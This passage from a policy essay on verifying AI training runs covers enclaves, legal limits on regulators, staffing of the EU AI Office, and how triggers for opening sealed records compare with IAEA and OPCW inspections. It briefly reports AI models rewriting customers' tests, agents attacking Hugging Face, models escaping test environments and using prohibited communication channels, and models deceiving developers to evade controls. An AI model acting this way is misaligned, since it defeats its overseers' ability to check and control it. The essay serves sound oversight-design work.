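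An evaluator can learn more this way than from a predicate, because it can use questions that the developer has never seen. But it can't explore freely, because the developer must approve each program. An evaluator that gets only an overall score also won't notice if one of the answers was strange.

### How secure enclaves are

Researchers have broken enclaves before. The 2024 team lists leaks from a processor's internal workings, deliberately caused faults, and side channels, in which an attacker infers a secret from something like timing. They argue that dealing with these flaws made enclaves on ordinary processors more mature. The version for AI chips was still in public beta when they ran their trial.

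Chip makers can patch some security flaws. Trask and colleagues point out that a user can refuse to send data to a chip whose firmware is older than a chosen version. But a patch can't protect data that an attacker has already copied, and some flaws are in the silicon. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing.

Users also have to trust parts of the system they can't inspect, and no patch will change that. The chip maker keeps the lowest layers of software closed. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. She is still hopeful because companies such as Apple and Google already sell privacy features that use enclaves and will lose customers if those features fail.

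Within one country, an enclave is probably a clear improvement on sending files, even if it is imperfect. An attacker must find a flaw in its design or get at the machine to break it, whereas in the bank regulator's case one badly protected account was enough.

### What the law lets a regulator demand, keep and share

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law usually doesn't let companies withhold trade secrets from regulators, though companies sometimes talk as if it did. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive leaves in place any rule that requires companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. The limits on what a regulator can demand come from the laws that give it its powers.

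Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, and can test a model if the documents aren't enough. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose and specify the information wanted, which must be necessary to show compliance. This is close to the principle that the state may ask only about compliance, but developers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks, and much of a training run could be relevant to that.

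Under Article 78 of the Act, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and must delete it once they no longer need it. The duty to delete is awkward for regulatory discovery, because officials may not realise for years that an old file matters. A sealed record largely avoids this problem, because the developer keeps the files.

Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal official who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority must lose their job and can go to prison for up to a year. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that a pesticide maker had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that the government could owe the company compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for disclosing data the company had submitted knowing that the government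 might disclose it. If lawmakers want officials to open sealed records later, they should therefore say who may open them, and whom those people may tell, before developers start sealing them.

Regulators without legal powers have to accept what companies offer. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

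### Monitoring for one purpose and using it for another

Some people worry more about how a government might lawfully use a monitoring system than about thieves. Singapore's government told the public in 2020 that it would use its TraceTogether app only to trace contacts of people with Covid-19. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime.

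Something similar could happen with AI. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could "centralize information and power". Gloria Z worries about mass surveillance and counts the loss of personal privacy, whether AI governance is the real reason or a pretext, among the worst ways governance could fail.

The risk depends on what officials monitor. Pre-training records contain little about any particular person beyond what is in the training data, but records of how people use a model could include their medical questions, political opinions and business plans. If regulators can search old records with new programs, as in Cankaya's design, a later government could search them for its critics, provided it could get the developer to hand over the data. A fixed predicate is much harder to misuse in this way, which may be the strongest reason to prefer it for any monitoring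 that involves users.

Baker and colleagues would confine monitoring to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which leaves out small companies and individuals but not the customers of a large model. Gloria Z suggests passing every request to a model through safety filters inside an enclave, so that nobody needs to read people's conversations. She also points out that an enclave can prove which program is running, but that program could store everything. Users would need someone they trust to read the code, and would need to know whenever it changed.

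### Who will read it

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, gave 37 and added that the unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 to the end of 2025. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reported about 35, out of roughly 145 people in the whole AI Office, and said that the work would probably take more than 150. It attributed slow hiring largely to EU salaries, which can't compete with AI companies' pay.

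AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people, though it isn't clear whether these were new recruits or the same team. The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

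Full records would overwhelm a team of this size. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident left records of millions of tokens. A record of 10 million tokens is about 7.5 million words, which would take a person 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 36 staff spent 1,600 hours a year reading, they would finish about 115 such records a year. About ten times that many agents used the message board in July. AI readers are faster, but the incident's investigators found them easily misled.

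A file on a regulator's server can be stolen whether or not anyone has read it, so collecting more files than officials can read increases the risk of leaks, and officials learn nothing from the extra files. With a sealed record, the regulator can wait until it has a reason to open it and someone available to read it.

### What perfect security would leave

If nobody could break into a regulator's computers, the thefts from the bank regulator and the Commission would not have happened, and extra copies would matter much less. These costs of insecure handling have the best evidence behind them, and regulators can reduce them by holding less information, examining records on site and using enclaves.

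Some costs would remain even without security failures. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues describe what they call the copy problem, which is that once people have a piece of information, little stops them from reusing it. An evaluator who studies one company's training method and then joins a competitor can't forget it. Contracts can forbid using it, but compliance is hard to check. Bluemke and colleagues also point out that overseers become a new group who know a great deal and need overseeing themselves. Even if the information stays secure, a government may change the purpose of its monitoring, or an office may take months to read what it asked for.

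Cryptography can reduce the copy problem when a program does the checking, but not when a person has to understand something new, as regulatory discovery usually requires. In that case, the choice of material matters more than how well it is secured. In the example of run B, two officials read only 24 episodes. They would have learned something about how the company trains its models, but they never needed the weights, which are the most dangerous part of the record to lose.

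## Whether a trigger can catch what nobody foresaw

In the example of run B, officials read 24 training episodes because several customers had complained and the law counted such complaints as a trigger. If nobody had complained, the record would have stayed closed. A sealed record is therefore only as useful as its triggers, and a trigger is itself a predicate, because somebody decides in advance which events count. A regulator that overlooked a danger when writing its rules could easily overlook it again when writing its triggers.

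### How much foresight a trigger needs

Some triggers depend much less than others on guessing the danger correctly.

| Trigger | What its authors must know beforehand | What can slip past |
|---|---|---|
| A measured limit, such as reinforcement learning taking more than half of a run's compute | Which quantity matters, and what level is worrying | Anything that nobody measures |
| An unexplained mismatch in the record | Two independent ways to measure the same thing | A dangerous run that the developer recorded honestly |
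| A reported incident | Roughly what kinds of harm to report | Harm that nobody notices or traces to the model |
| An alert from an employee or outside expert | Who may raise one, and with whom | Dangers that nobody with access recognises or dares to mention |
| Random selection | Nothing about the danger | Runs missing from the list, and features that the inspector doesn't recognise |

A regulator could try to make measured limits depend less on foresight by watching everything. Suppose a log contains 100 quantities, and the record opens if any of them differs from the developer's earlier runs by an amount seen in only 1 percent of ordinary runs. If the quantities vary independently, the chance that an ordinary run sets off at least one alarm is

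1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

To bring the overall chance of a false alarm down to 5 percent, the regulator would have to set each alarm so that only about one ordinary run in 2,000 triggers it. It would then miss many smaller changes that it would have caught by watching one quantity closely.

A mismatch can point to a problem without anyone guessing what the problem is. The 10,000 chips, for example, need 23 days to perform 10^25 operations. If electricity records show them running at full capacity for 23 days and the developer has declared only 4 × 10^24 operations, 6 × 10^24 are missing. The gap could come from an undeclared run, a failed experiment or a hardware fault, and the regulator can ask about it without knowing which. But run B would never set off this trigger, because its developer recorded everything truthfully. Mismatches expose false or incomplete records, so this trigger can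 miss a new danger in a run that was recorded accurately and in full.

Incident reports and alerts come from people, who can notice things that nobody listed. Run B's customers could see that the model was rewriting their tests without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. But they complained only after the model had caused trouble, and a model used only inside a company has no customers to complain. An employee could speak up earlier, at some risk to their job, but would have to understand what they were seeing.

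### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate trigger mostly opens the records of harmless runs if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose developers carry out 200 large runs a year and two are dangerous. The trigger catches a dangerous run 80 percent of the time and goes off for 5 percent of harmless ones. In an average year:

- dangerous runs opened: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6
- harmless runs opened: 198 × 0.05 = 9.9
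- share of openings that are justified: 1.6 / 11.5 ≈ 14 percent

So about six openings in seven would find nothing wrong. These figures are invented, but the result depends mainly on how rare dangerous runs are. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1 percent and the trigger still caught 80 percent of dangerous runs, 45 percent of openings would be justified. In practice, a stricter trigger would probably miss more dangerous runs.

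A low-effort first step helps more. Suppose the regulator begins with a letter asking for an explanation, as on the escalation ladder, and the replies lead it to clear nine in ten harmless runs but also one in ten dangerous runs. It would send 11.5 letters a year and open about 2.4 deeper investigations, of which 59 percent would be justified.

The 80 percent figure applies only to dangers that the trigger's designers foresaw. If a danger has nothing to do with what the trigger measures, dangerous runs set it off 5 percent of the time, as often as harmless ones do. The regulator would then open ten records a year and find a dangerous run about once a decade, the same rate as if it had picked the ten at random.

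### Opening records at random

Random selection does no worse against an unforeseen danger than against a familiar one. If a regulator gives each run a 5 percent chance of being opened, and 20 of the year's 200 runs share a hidden feature, the chance of opening at least one of the 20 is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

If the feature appears in 20 runs a year for three years, the chance of finding it rises to 95 percent. To reach 95 percent within one year, the regulator would have to open about 28 records instead of ten. Like other random checks, this one mostly misses rare features. If only two runs have the feature, the chance of finding it is just under 10 percent.

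The inspector must still recognise the feature. If someone who opens one of the 20 runs has only a one-in-four chance of seeing that it matters, the chance of a discovery falls from 64 percent to

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.25)^20 ≈ 22 percent

People may spot something more easily if it turns up twice, but the chance of opening two or more of the 20 runs is only 26 percent. Regulators could improve their odds by keeping notes from earlier years and having the same people read several records side by side.

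Studying the rule doesn't help a developer avoid a random check, because the rule contains nothing about what the regulator considers dangerous. But a developer can still avoid the check by leaving a run off the list, as Iraq did when it failed to declare some of its uranium. Random selection therefore works best alongside a search for mismatches, which can show that the list is incomplete.

### North Korea's plutonium

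The IAEA asked North Korea for access because of an unexplained mismatch, and North Korea refused. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and gave the agency its first inventory of nuclear material in May 1992. The inventory included a small amount of plutonium, which North Korea said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

Separating plutonium leaves radioactive waste, and samples of the two should match. The director general of the IAEA (1993) told the UN Security Council that North Korea's samples didn't. The mismatch suggested that there was plutonium North Korea hadn't declared and waste the inspectors hadn't seen. The samples also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in several operations rather than one. The agency could tell that the inventory was wrong without knowing whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams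 or kilograms.

Satellite pictures from a third party then showed where the waste might be. When agency officials visited one building in September 1992, their hosts said it had a single storey. The pictures, taken during construction, showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. At a second site, someone had covered what looked like a waste store with earth and planted trees on top.

The agency first asked for an informal visit, which it thought would be "less dramatic" than a special inspection. Special inspections are its strongest legal power and let inspectors visit places outside a state's declaration. North Korea didn't agree to the visit, so on 9 February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea replied that they were military and, on 12 March, announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found it in breach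 of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. A week later, according to an IAEA report to its member states, the agency said it would consider ways to protect military secrets at the two sites, but it got no response.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June. In May 1994 it removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that stopped inspectors from working out the reactor's history, which could have settled how much plutonium it had made. An agreement with the United States froze the programme later that year, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. The IAEA says it was never able to verify the original inventory.

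This trigger worked as its supporters would hope. Inspectors noticed that something was missing without knowing what North Korea had done, but they could not make it open the sites. A developer that refused to open a sealed record could also destroy evidence. Its commitments would expose any later change to the data but could not bring back deleted files. A trigger should therefore first bar the developer from deleting anything, which would burden it little and reveal nothing.

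### The challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a stronger power on paper. Any member state can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect any site in another member state, declared or not. The treaty makes these "challenge inspections" hard to block. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop one and needs a three-quarters majority (Tucker, 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The council has 41 members, so 31 would have to vote against the inspection.

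By 2002 no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty and Cuba had accused the United States. Tucker expected that politics, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory inspection would influence any request. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, the American official John Bolton gave another reason, that the OPCW was "a very troubled organization". Money could also be a problem. In the fictional case used in Tucker's workshop, the OPCW had no separate budget for challenge inspections, so sending 30 inspectors meant fewer routine visits to chemical plants.

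Syria gave states much better grounds to request a challenge inspection. It joined the convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the OPCW oversaw the elimination of the chemical weapons it declared. In 2014 there were new reports that toxic chemicals were being used in the war, and doubts grew about whether Syria's declaration was complete. The Executive Council had already ordered inspections of any suspicious site that a member state identified, and had left itself no power to stop them. According to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019), no state used this option or requested a challenge inspection. States seem to have feared the political risk, and a failed inspection could have damaged the procedure.

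The OPCW instead sent teams with Syria's consent. The inspectors got into the country but depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. They also had no terms of reference negotiated by member states, which left them open to accusations of bias. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging states to set a precedent by requesting a challenge inspection.

In May 2026, after the fall of President Assad, OPCW inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that his government had hidden from them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. The British government's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* reports that 42 were destroyed in August. A challenge inspection might have missed them, since inspectors would have needed to know roughly where to look.

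### Triggers in the AI laws

The EU AI Act combines several kinds of trigger, including expert alerts under Article 90. The Commission's scientific panel has 60 members, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It can alert the Commission if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs among the models with systemic risk. The experts must be able to describe the danger, but nobody needs to have listed it beforehand, so this trigger is much less restrictive than a compute threshold.

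Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand documents and test a model when those documents fall short. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel, and it can ask for access that includes source code. Under Article 89, businesses that build products on a model can file a complaint, which according to Mondaq could give the Commission grounds to open an inquiry.

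In California, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
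- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone when they attacked Hugging Face, so probably only the last item could cover the attack. Whether it does would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much the episode revealed about catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge both. This is the gap Whitford identified, and it shows that a reporting duty can fail like any other predicate. New York's RAISE Act, whose duties do not yet apply, sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline.

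California also protects certain employees from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. This is most useful to someone who can already explain the danger. An engineer who has only noticed that a training run looks strange might not be sure the protection applies.

### The Commission's first requests

In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies' goodwill. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about another model had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine a company simply for refusing an information request, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

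The two sets of requests the Commission sent in late August had different triggers. The set about copyright and training data went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. This trigger is about as simple as a trigger can be, since a company had either published the required summary or not.

The other set concerned safety and security. It followed incidents in which models had broken out of their test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. The Commission was also concerned that OpenAI's models had communicated through channels the company's rules prohibited, including RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. The headline of cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic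 as recipients, but Arab 48 reported on 11 October that the Commission had not named any companies.

By that date the Commission was reviewing the replies. The requests don't establish that anyone broke the law, and there was no public finding against a company. The Commission was also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself.

The requests went out about six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which is quick compared with the Volkswagen case. But the trigger depended on the victim going public. According to Mondaq, the questions also covered monitoring of models already on the market, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an internal model. The Commission may have asked about internal models too, but it hasn't published the requests.

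### Making triggers easier to use

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a challenge inspection hard to stop, but a state still has to accuse another state by requesting one. An automatic trigger removes that step. If the fingerprint of a network tap doesn't match the developer's log, the agreed first stage can begin without an official having to make an accusation. This works for mismatches and measured limits, but somebody still has to judge an alert or an incident report. The law could give that job to an expert panel and set a deadline for its decision.

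The regulator also needs to be able to open a record, find nothing and carry on. If it publicly accused a developer each time it opened a record, it would be wrong in about six of seven cases in the earlier example, and after a few such mistakes it would probably stop asking. It could avoid this by keeping the first stage small and confidential. For run B, that meant a letter and one opened number.

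An inspection need not involve an accusation. In 1992 Romania's new government asked the IAEA for a special inspection, to build confidence that it had given up the previous regime's nuclear weapons programme. The agency reported the results four months later, and the affair "did not make headlines", according to Harvard's Belfer Center. A developer facing false rumours could likewise ask a regulator to open part of its record, though one with something to hide presumably wouldn't.

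Random openings can help hide which openings were prompted by suspicion. If a regulator opened ten records a year at random as well as the 11.5 that its trigger selected, about half of all openings would be random. A developer whose record was opened could not tell whether a colleague had reported it. This uncertainty protects whistleblowers, much as it would have protected intelligence sources under the chemical weapons treaty. The protection is weaker if the regulator asks an unusually specific question, so at least the first questions should be the same for everyone.

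Regular use would also keep the procedure credible. Tucker reported that officials and analysts worried challenge inspections would lose their credibility if nobody requested one. He also warned that the first inspection would set the tone for the rest, so a mistake could be damaging. With ten random openings a year, no single opening would matter much, and both sides would learn how to handle confidential material. Trial inspections at British government sites led to a similar conclusion, that no building was too sensitive to allow inspectors some form of access.

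The remaining problem is that the inspected party can refuse. In *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria*, Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt (2009) wrote that North Korea's refusal had made the agency hesitant to request special inspections elsewhere, even when it had good reason to. At the time, it had used the power only in Romania and North Korea. They wanted the agency to request access to three Syrian sites that it suspected were linked to a destroyed building thought to have housed a secret reactor.

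Some people objected that Syria was innocent until proven guilty. Acton and colleagues replied that this principle suits a person, who can't stop a police investigation, but not a state that can prevent anyone from proving its guilt by keeping inspectors out. They proposed that a refusal lead to a formal finding of non-compliance. The board could then refer the case to the Security Council for information only, with no sanctions if Syria cooperated. Inspectors have less reason to fear asking for access if they know that a refusal has a definite but limited consequence.

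Within one country or the EU, the law can set that consequence. The Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. A company might still pay the fine rather than reveal something worse, so a regulator could assume the least favourable answer that fits the commitments it already holds. If the developer of run B refused to open its reinforcement learning figure, the regulator could treat the whole run as reinforcement learning and apply whatever duties followed.

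A state that refuses another state's inspectors faces no such authority. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen* reports that Iran has allowed almost no IAEA inspections since the United States and Israel attacked its nuclear sites, and that for now it has declined even to discuss resuming them. The agency most wants to check uranium that Iran had enriched almost to weapons grade before the attacks. The agency's head has proposed a gradual return, starting with technical talks. Rival states that agreed to seal records of their AI training could end up in the same position, where each side still holds the commitments but nobody is willing to open the data behind them.
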